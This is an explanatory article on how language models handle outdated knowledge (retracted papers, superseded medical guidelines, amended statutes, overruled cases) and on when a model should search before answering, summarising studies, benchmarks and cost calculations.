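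The three tools sold for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several rely on fixed databases that nobody regularly updates from the retraction records, while general chatbots search more widely. The scoring was strict, since "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools reliably, and a tool could avoid an error in the overview by not finding the paper. The newest model in any of these tests is ChatGPT 5, and paid versions or later models may do better.

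### Checking the record

A model can't make up for missing information by guessing which papers will be retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026, and journals retracted 4,323 of them, or about 1 in 2,400. A model that warned of a possible retraction every time it cited a paper would give roughly 2,400 false warnings for each correct one. Citing retracted work is a known warning sign, but only 2.3% of non-review papers that cited five or more retracted papers were retracted in that period. Warnings about those papers would still be wrong more than 40 times for each time they were right.

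A language model can check whether a paper has been retracted by looking it up. Crossref, the organisation that registers most papers' permanent identifiers (DOIs), distributes the Retraction Watch database, and a program can check a DOI against it automatically. PubMed, the American index of biomedical papers, has its own retraction flags. Checking both is best because neither is complete. Mohasel Arjomandi found 3,205 papers that PubMed flags as retracted but that are missing from Retraction Watch, and most of their retraction notices date from 2024 or later. PubMed flags only 89% of the papers it indexes that are in the Retraction Watch database.

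The retraction check works only if the model has the right paper. A DOI from memory may belong to a different article or to none. DeepSeek-V3's 82 invented references would have passed any search for retractions, because papers that don't exist have no retraction notices. The program should first confirm that the DOI leads to the title the model has given, and treat the source as unverified if it doesn't. If the DOI matches and the program finds no retraction, the model can cite the paper without a flag.

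Developers could also attach the retraction notice to every copy of a retracted paper in the training data. This might teach models the connection between the paper and its retraction, which they now miss, though none of these studies tried this. Models respond well to a retraction when it is in the text they are given. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full texts noticed in eight of nine cases. The 2025 study accidentally included two articles with retraction notices in place of their abstracts, and GPT-4o mini scored them 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4.

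Deleting retracted papers from the training data seems less promising than marking them. Citing articles, reviews and Wikipedia pages would still contain the finding, and the model would lose the text most likely to link that finding to the retraction notice. Mohasel Arjomandi's published dataset lists 2.26 million citations to or from retracted papers, which a developer could use to find and mark some of those passages. In *Dead Science Walking*, a paper on AI systems that do research, Chauhan (2026) argues that developers should disclose what their training collections contain and that evaluations should score awareness of retractions. Neither marking nor deletion can cover papers that journals retract after the training data is complete, so a model would still need to check for retractions.

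When a model can't check whether a paper has been retracted, it can state how strong the evidence is instead of resting a claim on that paper alone. "Several independent trials found a benefit" will usually still be true if one trial is retracted, but a claim based on a single paper loses all its support if that paper is. In the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated, the odds that removing retracted trials would reverse the direction of the effect were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten studies as for one of twenty or more. The model has to count independent experiments rather than articles, because fifty articles that repeat a result may all cite the same experiment.

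In June 2024, *Nature* retracted a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease. A model trained before then could write, "A 2006 study in mice reported that one form of amyloid protein impairs memory." That sentence remains accurate after the retraction. A model that has found the retraction notice should add that the journal has withdrawn the paper. It should not conclude that amyloid plays no part in the disease, because most of the evidence on that question comes from other studies.

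## Replaced medical guidance and overruled law

Unlike a retraction, which withdraws a paper without replacing it, a revised medical guideline or amended statute replaces the old text on a known date, and anyone who looks can see which version is current. But a model learns both versions, and repeating the old one can lead to a harmful treatment or a lost case.

### How fast medical conclusions change

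*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures to see when new evidence called for an update. It counted three signals that a review needed updating: a change in statistical significance, a change of at least half in the size of a main effect, or an important new finding such as a harm. Half the reviews had such a signal within 5.5 years, 23% within two years, and 7% by the day they were published. Reviews on heart disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

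If the rate of change is constant, a median of 5.5 years implies a mean of about eight, so the chance of a signal within 18 months is about 17%. But few of these signals overturn a review's conclusion. Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019), in *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, found that updates in 2003 led to a major change of conclusion in only 2.8% of reviews. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports a changed conclusion in 8 of 204 updated reviews, or 4%. At that rate, if reviews are updated every three years (the median in the first study), the chance of a changed conclusion over 18 months is about 2%.

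That figure is probably too low, because reviews often fall behind the evidence. By the end of 2018, the reviews that Bastian and colleagues followed had gone a median of seven years without an update. Still, a model that flagged the main conclusion of every review would mostly be flagging conclusions that still hold. Effect sizes are more likely to have changed, so a model that quotes a percentage should give the year of the review it comes from.

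Practices that doctors adopted without good trials are more likely to be overturned. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for *medical reversals*, established practices that turn out in a randomised trial to be no better than an older or lesser treatment. Of 3,017 trials, 1,644 tested an established practice, and 396 of those (24%) were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) identified another 64 in three cancer journals. Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, so the 24% rate can't be assumed to hold for medicine as a whole.

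### Questions whose verdict changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested whether models know the newer conclusion. It used abstracts of reviews published between 2000 and early 2024 by the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that specialises in such reviews. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. This gave 16,501 questions.

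Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them, or about a third. A physician and a biomedical engineer checked these 512 by hand. The share is much higher than 4% partly because each question had nearly three versions on average, and partly because any move between the three verdicts counts as a change. The most common move was from "not enough information" to a definite answer.

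Eight models then answered from memory. The scores are macro F1, which averages a score for each verdict, with 100 as perfect.

| Model | All questions | Changed questions, latest verdict | Changed questions, old verdict | Answers that matched the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 32.2% |
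| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 35.3 | 36.3 | 37.1% |

Every model did worse on the changed questions, by 3 to 13 points, and six of the eight agreed more with the old verdicts than with the latest ones. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but the table supports this only weakly. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would match the old one a third of the time, and most models are within a few points of that. Questions on which reviewers changed their minds are also likely to be harder than average, even for a model with current knowledge.

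The models' explanations are better evidence, since they often cited reviews more than a decade old. On the full set, five models' average score was also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The researchers report that all the models had 2023 cutoffs, which can't explain a decline that starts six years earlier.

### Probiotics for premature babies

One of the 512 questions concerns necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys bowel tissue, mostly in premature babies. In 2014 a Cochrane review concluded that probiotics (live bacteria given with feeds) prevent severe cases and deaths, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". The 2023 version rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials to inform policy. A 2020 version had already come to much the same conclusions. In autumn 2023 the US Food and Drug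 Administration warned hospitals about these products after a premature baby given one died of an infection with the bacterium it contained.

When asked whether probiotics reduce the risk, Mistral 24B answered that they can and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. It did not mention the review's later versions.

The newer review did not find that probiotics fail, so a model that switched to saying "probiotics don't work" would be making a new error. A good answer would be, "Trials suggest that probiotics lower the risk, but Cochrane's 2023 review found the evidence too uncertain to settle policy, especially for the smallest babies. Its 2014 version recommended them much more strongly. There have also been rare serious infections." A model that knows only the 2014 review should give its finding with the year and add that Cochrane updates its reviews, since a doctor can quickly find the latest version.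 The model doesn't need to flag its description of the disease as possibly outdated.

### Two versions of a guideline

Medical guidelines have version numbers, which make the effect of a training cutoff easier to test. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, tests models on 363 multiple-choice questions based on the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data the study assumes includes the newer version, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse.

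The study attributes the difference to the training dates. But the two older models are weaker in general, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of older knowledge from the effect of lower ability. COVID-19 treatment is also one of the most discussed subjects in recent medicine.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) covered medicine more broadly in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* and got a less clear-cut result. They compared successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic and extracted 721 differences between an old version and the current one. They turned each difference into a question with five options: the current advice, the old advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the old advice 15% of the time, although each question gave the year of the guideline.

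Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. A model is therefore less reliable on a guideline from two years before its cutoff than on one from ten years before.

Two OpenAI models in the study show how caution can reduce correct answers as well as outdated ones. GPT-4.1 never chose "I don't know", and it gave the old advice 17% of the time and the current advice 71%. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 37% of questions, and it gave the old advice 8% of the time and the current advice 45%. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave 9 fewer outdated answers than GPT-4.1 and 26 fewer correct ones.

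The models were also poor at dating changes in advice. The researchers took advice that had exactly two versions and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each version held. Correct answers would switch from the old version to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in under 4% of cases, and in 78% they switched back and forth between years without any pattern. A model that gives the current advice correctly may therefore be wrong about when it came in, and should be wary of adding a date such as "since 2019" from memory.

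### When the latest guideline is not the best supported

One could object that a model should follow the evidence, and that the latest guideline is not always better supported. Past reversals give this objection some force. National stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although no good trial had tested them in stroke patients. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings had clots, compared with 10.5% of those without, and 5% had adverse effects, compared with 1%. Before that trial, a model that repeated the current guideline would have given wrong advice even though its information was up to date.

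Advice can also return to an earlier position. In 2002 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended mammograms from the age of 40. In 2009 it raised the routine starting age to 50, and in 2024 it went back to 40. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count screening women in their forties as a reversal because the 2006 results of a British trial showed no significant reduction in deaths. But a longer follow-up of the same trial, published in 2020, found fewer deaths from breast cancer in the first ten years.

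The date of a guideline can show whether it is current, but not whether the evidence supports it. When a model reports a recommendation, it should name the body that issued it and the year, and discuss the trials separately if they support a different conclusion. It should not replace the current guideline with its own reading of the evidence without saying so, because a patient whose doctor follows the guideline needs to know what it recommends.

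### How law goes out of date

In law, authority counts for more than evidence. Even a badly reasoned decision by the highest court binds the courts below it until that court or the legislature changes the rule.

A legislature can repeal a statute or amend part of it, sometimes a single word. Amending acts often give editing instructions, such as replacing "in writing" with "in text form", so a model that has learned the old statute and the amendment still has to combine them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which language models produced exactly the right combined text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A later act can also displace an earlier one without mentioning it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a test built on such relationships, includes cases where new tax brackets replace old ones with no explicit repeal, which a search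 for the word "repealed" would miss.

A court *overrules* a decision when it declares, in a later case, that the decision is no longer binding. This differs from reversal, which happens on appeal within the same case. Because one decision may settle several points, a court can overrule only part of it. In 1992 the US Supreme Court kept the central holding of *Roe v. Wade*, a right to abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb, but discarded the decision's separate rules for each trimester. *Roe* then remained good law in part until the Court overruled the rest in 2022.

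Decisions that relied on an overruled case may still be binding. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But the Court said that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remained binding. A model that learned *Chevron* was overruled would be wrong to treat all those rulings as void.

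### Old law that still applies

The newest version of a statute is sometimes the wrong one to use. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains the principle of non-retroactivity, under which the law in force when events happened generally governs them, so a question about a contract signed in 2018 may need the version in force that year.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested both kinds of error on German statutes. Its first set had 115 questions that depended on amendments made after November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a handwritten signature that January. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would do about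 as well, and neither model's reasoning was fully correct on any question. The prompt gave the models a set phrase for declining when they lacked information. Claude used it 22 times and ChatGPT never did.

Both models could apply the new law when the researchers supplied it. Given the statutes in force on the date of the events, each reached the right outcome on at least 83% of the questions.

The other 197 questions required an older version of the law. In March 2020, for example, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million, and the cap for the same company is now €1.5 million. A company that lost €1.2 million through a negligent audit that month can recover only €1 million. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were right between 35% and 50% of the time on the questions that depended on a single provision.

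Under Thai law, the same question can have opposite answers depending on the date. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes the case of a woman who died without a spouse, children or parents, and whose sister claimed her old-age payment. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the text then in force left out siblings. A 2015 amendment let siblings inherit when there are no closer heirs. A model awarded the sister the money when given the current text and refused her claim when given the older one.

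Many amendments don't change the answer. The researchers gave 13 models either the text in force or the current text for sections that had changed. Reading the wrong version lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10 on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, but did not lower it on the 331 where only the wording had changed. A model that flagged every amended section would have raised a false alarm on 44% of the questions.

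### Recognising an overruled case

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one. Each model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. The first task was to name the case or cases that the later decision overruled. The second was to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether it overruled a named case. The third asked whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible.

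| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

GPT-5 answered incorrectly that 55 of the 236 overrulings had not happened, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 also did much worse on old cases, naming the overruled case correctly for 82% of decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, though only 17 decisions were that old.

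These models were given text that contained the answer, so their errors came from misreading it, not from a training cutoff. Newer models may well read better. Every pair in the test is a real overruling, so the test can't measure how often a model would call a case overruled when a later court had only mentioned it or declined to extend it.

### Citators

Lawyers use a *citator*, rather than memory, to check whether a decision has been overruled. This service records how later decisions have treated each earlier one and marks doubtful cases with coloured flags. The main American citators are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite.

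The citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite often disagree. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, examined 357 citations that at least one of the three had labelled as negative. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, reports that all three found negative treatment in only 53 of them, or 15%. Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the truly negative citations, and BCite more than two thirds. The sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each service mislabelled at least one, and one mislabelled three.

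Language models are not yet an obvious replacement for the commercial services. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave four models the relevant paragraphs from 239 of Hellyer's citations and asked them to sort each citation into one of five groups by how it treated the earlier case. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 79%, but always choosing "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because 156 of the citations belonged to that group. Gemini found 21 of the 30 citations that marked a case as invalidated and wrongly gave that label to four others. It also recognised only five of ten neutral citations that the commercial services had flagged by mistake.

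The software company Filevine has launched an AI citator, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026). The non-profit Free Law Project is building an open one that grades negative treatment by severity, according to its *Citator annotation updates* (2025).

A model with access to a citator should use it to find the later decision and read what that decision says about the case. A red flag on KeyCite means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the user cares about. If the model can't check, it can still say what a case decided and in what year without a caveat, because only the claim that the case is still binding may be out of date.

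### Why a newer cutoff is not enough

Retraining a model on more recent text adds statements of the new rule without removing statements of the old one. Suppose people write 100 texts a year about a rule, and after 20 years another rule replaces it. A model whose training data ends a year later has 2,000 texts that state the old rule and at most 100 that state the new one. Moving the cutoff forward another year improves the ratio from 20:1 to 10:1. Texts that state the old rule stay in the majority until the new one has been in force for 20 years.

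Vladika and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 for the titles of the Cochrane reviews in their test and found that mentions declined almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones.

Legal text accumulates in the same way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that 51% cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Those decisions were right when the judges wrote them, and nobody edits them afterward. Published advice also goes out of date. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) reports that a third of the answers in a collection of Vietnamese legal questions now cite a law no longer in force.

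Counts explain only part of this. In the test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 chose current medical advice almost five times as often as the old advice, and the COVID-19 results suggest that a newer cutoff helps when a change gets enough attention. A new guideline often states what it replaces, and a model can learn from that. A model is most likely to miss changes that few people write about, including many that took effect years before its cutoff.

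A model that recalls two versions of a rule should choose between them by date rather than by familiarity, because the more familiar version is often the older one. That means using the current guideline for a treatment decision today, and usually the law in force when the events took place for a legal dispute.

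## Deciding when to check a claim before answering

A model with a search tool doesn't have to rely on memory for the current guideline or the present officeholder. But searching takes time and money, and most of what people ask about hasn't changed. The basic rule is to check when the chance that a claim has gone stale, multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer, is greater than the cost of a search:

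p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the claim has changed, L is the loss if the model gets the claim wrong, and c is the loss from running the search.

The cost c includes the search fee and the user's waiting time. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decide when to search on 500 questions and report search bills of $0.94 and $5.80. At the 32% search rate they give for that task, a search cost somewhere between 0.6 and 3.6 cents. If the fee is 2 cents and a user who values their time at $15 an hour waits seven seconds, c is about 5 cents.

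### A quiz question and a medical question

Suppose someone writing a pub quiz asks for the tallest building in a certain country. If such records last ten years on average and the gap is 18 months, there is a 14% chance that the answer has changed. The embarrassment of a wrong answer might be worth 20 cents. The expected loss is then 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 cents, so the model should answer from memory and give the year of the record. If the quiz writer asks who holds a certain office, the chance that the answer has changed is 31%. The expected loss is then about 6 cents, which is just enough to justify a search.

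Suppose a patient asks whether doctors still recommend a certain treatment. Studies of updated medical reviews suggest only about a 2% chance that the conclusion has changed in 18 months. But if one wrong answer in 100 leads to $10,000 of harm, L is $100 and the expected loss is $2, which is 40 times the cost of a search. Checking would pay for itself even if the chance of a change were 1 in 1,000. The model should therefore check the medical claim rather than the building record, even though the medical claim is seven times less likely to have changed.

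These sums assume that a search always produces the right answer. In practice it may miss the change, or it may turn up a bad source that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If a search corrects a stale claim with probability r and spoils an unchanged one with probability h, the net gain in accuracy is:

p × r − (1 − p) × h

With r at 90% and h at 2%, the gain for the medical question is 0.018 − 0.0196, so searching would do slightly more harm than good. This is because there are 49 unchanged claims the search could spoil for every stale one it could correct. If the model goes straight to the guideline and h falls to 0.1%, the gain is 1.7 percentage points, worth $1.70. So when a claim is unlikely to have changed but an error would be serious, the choice of source matters as much as the decision to search.

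Searching can make a good answer worse. Wu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b describe people and things that came up in real chat logs, with and without search. Of the 150 answers that were highly accurate from memory, 48 got worse with search, while 154 of the other 350 improved. Nearly all of the 48 fell only from the top accuracy band to the middle one, and some would have changed on a second attempt even without search. The chance that a search spoils a correct answer, h, is therefore probably far below a third for a short factual claim.

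### Why confidence is a poor trigger

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) bases the decision to search on the model's chance of being right. It multiplies the value of a correct answer by a discount, γ, if the model searched for it. Searching is then worthwhile when the chance of being right after a search, times γ, is at least the chance of being right from memory. If a search would make the model 85% likely to be right and γ is 0.9, the model should search whenever its chance of being right from memory is below about 77%.

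The model's own confidence, the obvious estimate of that chance, can be badly wrong. On one set of questions about obscure facts, a model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618, or about 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced the error to 0.029 by rescaling the stated confidence to match results on other questions.

Rescaling corrects general overconfidence, but it makes the same adjustment to every answer with the same stated confidence, whether the fact is permanent or four years old. For a model with an October 2022 cutoff, high confidence that Bob Chapek ran Disney was justified, but the model did not change when he left the next month.

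### A probe for outdated facts

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* tests whether a better signal exists inside the model. The researchers used Wikidata's dated records to write 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each giving the identity of a head of government, a head coach, the chair of an organisation or the owner of a company. They counted a fact as changed if the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differed from the one in April 2026.

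As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded these numbers at the start of each answer and used them to train a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the fact has changed if the total is above zero. They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, keeping all questions about one fact in the same group so that the probe couldn't just memorise the answer.

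Across six models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of error averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. One of these methods uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Flagging only high-entropy answers missed 55% of the cases in which a model named someone who had left before its training cutoff, and 31% of those outdated answers were more confident than the typical correct one.

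The probe could have scored well using the year alone, because a question about 2025 is much more likely to involve a changed fact than one about 2015. With questions about all years, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. The lower figures of 0.80 to 0.93 are more reliable because they come from training and testing only on questions about years after each model's cutoff.

The probe might also have learned to recognise old names. Llama 2 named Toshiba as the 2020 owner of the computer maker Dynabook, which Sharp owned that year. The training cutoff doesn't explain this error, because Sharp's ownership was already on record when Llama 2's training data ended in 2022. On all six models, the probe's average score was negative for errors of this kind and positive for outdated answers about changed facts. A second probe distinguished outdated answers from apparently invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to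 0.99.

To see whether the signal carries over to new kinds of fact, the researchers extended the data to 18 kinds, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88 when the training data included every kind.

They then simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers and used different methods to choose which ones.

| Method of choosing answers to check | Stale facts caught |
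|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Variation in meaning across repeated answers | 24% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word fragment | 45% |
| How often the fact changed before the cutoff | 49% |
| Probe trained to detect changed facts | 63% |

The probe still missed more than a third of the stale facts. Entropy did surprisingly well for a measure with an average AUROC of 0.53, so the exact gap between it and the probe may not be reliable. The simulation also gave the system the correct answer to every question it checked, whereas a real search would sometimes fail.

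### What the probe could be reading

A model can't contain news of events after its training, so the probe must be detecting something that was predictable at the cutoff. The past rate of change explains part of the result, since a club that replaces its coach every year will probably do so again. A formula using only that rate had an AUROC of 0.71 on facts with at least one earlier change, better than any confidence measure. But the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, and 0.78 on facts with no earlier change, which the formula can't rank.

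The amount of dated text seems to matter too. The researchers counted how often people and organisations in the answers appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. (Dolma is only a stand-in, because the six models' own training data isn't public.)

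In a further test, researchers asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases, so the probe can't be relying on the question alone. That figure may be too high, because some comparisons used as many as 985 questions, more than a fifth of the dataset, and so may have included facts the probes were trained on.

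The probe most likely detects signs, left by the training text, that a fact was about to change. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, who left office in January 2023. The model's cutoff was September 2022, when the campaign to succeed Wolf was well under way and the law barred him from running again. Text about that campaign could have left a trace in the model that Wolf would soon leave office, even though "Wolf" remained the most familiar answer. A model with a later cutoff would have learned of a governor who had only just taken office. If this is right, the probe should work best for changes that people were already writing about and worst for surprises, such as a sudden death or a retraction.

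The six models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their cutoffs run from September 2022 to June 2024. Nearly all the facts concern who holds a position or owns something. The researchers leave medical guidelines, legislation and larger models to future work. A probe needs access to hidden states, so only the developer can use one on a closed model. The developer wouldn't need to know the exact cutoff, though. When the researchers treated the cutoff as uncertain by a year either way and dropped the ambiguous training facts, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

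For everyone else, the past rate of change is the best substitute in the table. It requires no access to the model and identified 49% of the stale facts.

### Maduro's capture and the search that didn't happen

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an attack on Caracas. Hours later, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested any such reports came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

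*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, disputes this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The centre concludes that ChatGPT could already have found the information and that the failure was in deciding whether to search.

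Chat products use automated routing to determine whether a search is worth the expense, based on signals in the question and its context. Companies don't disclose how their routing works. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged a question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to the answer.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, blames the models themselves because, he argues, they lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. He also found that ChatGPT's answer seemed to be fixed within a couple of hours, and suspects that OpenAI's staff patched it by hand. If they did, the correct answer the Tow Center got on 5 January may reflect that patch or two more days of news coverage, so it doesn't show that routing varies at random. But a patch made within hours would also have to work outside the model's training,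 so it is still true that the news was available and the product failed to use it.

The two publications also disagree about who is responsible. *Wired* advised readers to remember that chatbots are probably stuck in the past. CJR replied that users can't see or control the signals that determine whether a search runs, and that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if a plain question about current events doesn't trigger one. CJR has the better argument for products with search, while *Wired*'s advice suits models without it. Neither position excuses the denial, because training text that ended in September 2024 was no evidence about what happened in January 2026.

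An audit of five commercial models suggests that a model's decision to search depends too much on how the question is worded. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about facts in the news on 17 and 18 November 2025 and another 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. When a news question included a hint of time, such as a year or the word "recent", they searched 98% and 99% of the time, but without a hint those rates fell to 82% and 77%.

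Many questions with outdated answers contain no hint that the answer may have changed. Someone who asks "Can my landlord evict me by email?" has no reason to add "as of this month". The kind of claim the answer will contain is a better trigger for checking, and even a small classifier can often identify it from the question.

Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times. This suggests a simple rule: a model that has a search tool and is about to write "I don't know" or "this may have changed" should search first. (The audit was small and had faults. Pathirage and Srijomkwan could not tell when Gemini had searched, and by mistake GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to limit its searches.)

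### A rule against answering from memory

For some questions, the developer can decide in advance when the model should check. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a rule about over-the-counter medicines for children. If Claude can search, it must find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, for instance on DailyMed, the US government's database of drug labels. If it can't search or find the label, it "doesn't give a number from memory" and directs the person to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

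Anthropic's stated reason is that the dose depends on the child's weight and the specific product, and that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. The rule therefore guards against misremembered doses as well as outdated ones. It also specifies the source to check, which keeps h low. When L is large enough, p × L exceeds c at almost any p, so the search is worthwhile and the model doesn't need to estimate how likely the label is to have changed.

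The rule applies only when the person says the medicine is for a child, and it exempts health professionals asking for their work. A ban on all medical figures from memory would withhold a lot of sound information, but refusing in this case does little harm because a parent who has the bottle can read the correct dose from it.

### Searching every time

A product could avoid faulty routing by searching before every answer. This would probably have prevented the Maduro denials, and it becomes more attractive as searches get cheaper. But for many questions, searching would improve the answers almost not at all. The five models that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested answered at least 98.5% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without searching.

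On harder questions, searching can bring a small average gain in accuracy relative to its cost. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested a model on 400 questions that required combining several facts, such as a poet's birthplace. Allowing the model to search raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and its token use from 1,069 to 6,829 per question. At $1 per million tokens, the extra 5,760 tokens cost 0.58 cents. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents, the 4.2-point gain is worth 0.84 cents, so searching is profitable, but a search fee of one cent would make it a loss. The gain would be larger on questions about recent changes, since the model can't answer them from memory.

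Searching only on the questions where it helps would be better than searching on all of them, but those questions are hard to predict. The benefit of searching had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across questions, and the methods that Ning and colleagues trained on earlier results explained less than 2% of that variation. Wu and colleagues scored GPT-5.5's factual accuracy at 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself whether to search. Picking the better of the two answers to each question in hindsight gave 0.94, but part of that improvement is luck, because picking the higher of two noisy scores raises the average even when searching makes no difference.

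Constant searching can also make a model answer questions it should decline. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions the models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The computation used per correct response doubled.

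This weakness matters for pending trials and open conjectures, where the right answer may be that nobody knows yet. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while it declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable ones. Search results stating that the answer was unknown helped models decline, so a model checking an open question should look for a recent statement that it is still open, as well as for a solution.

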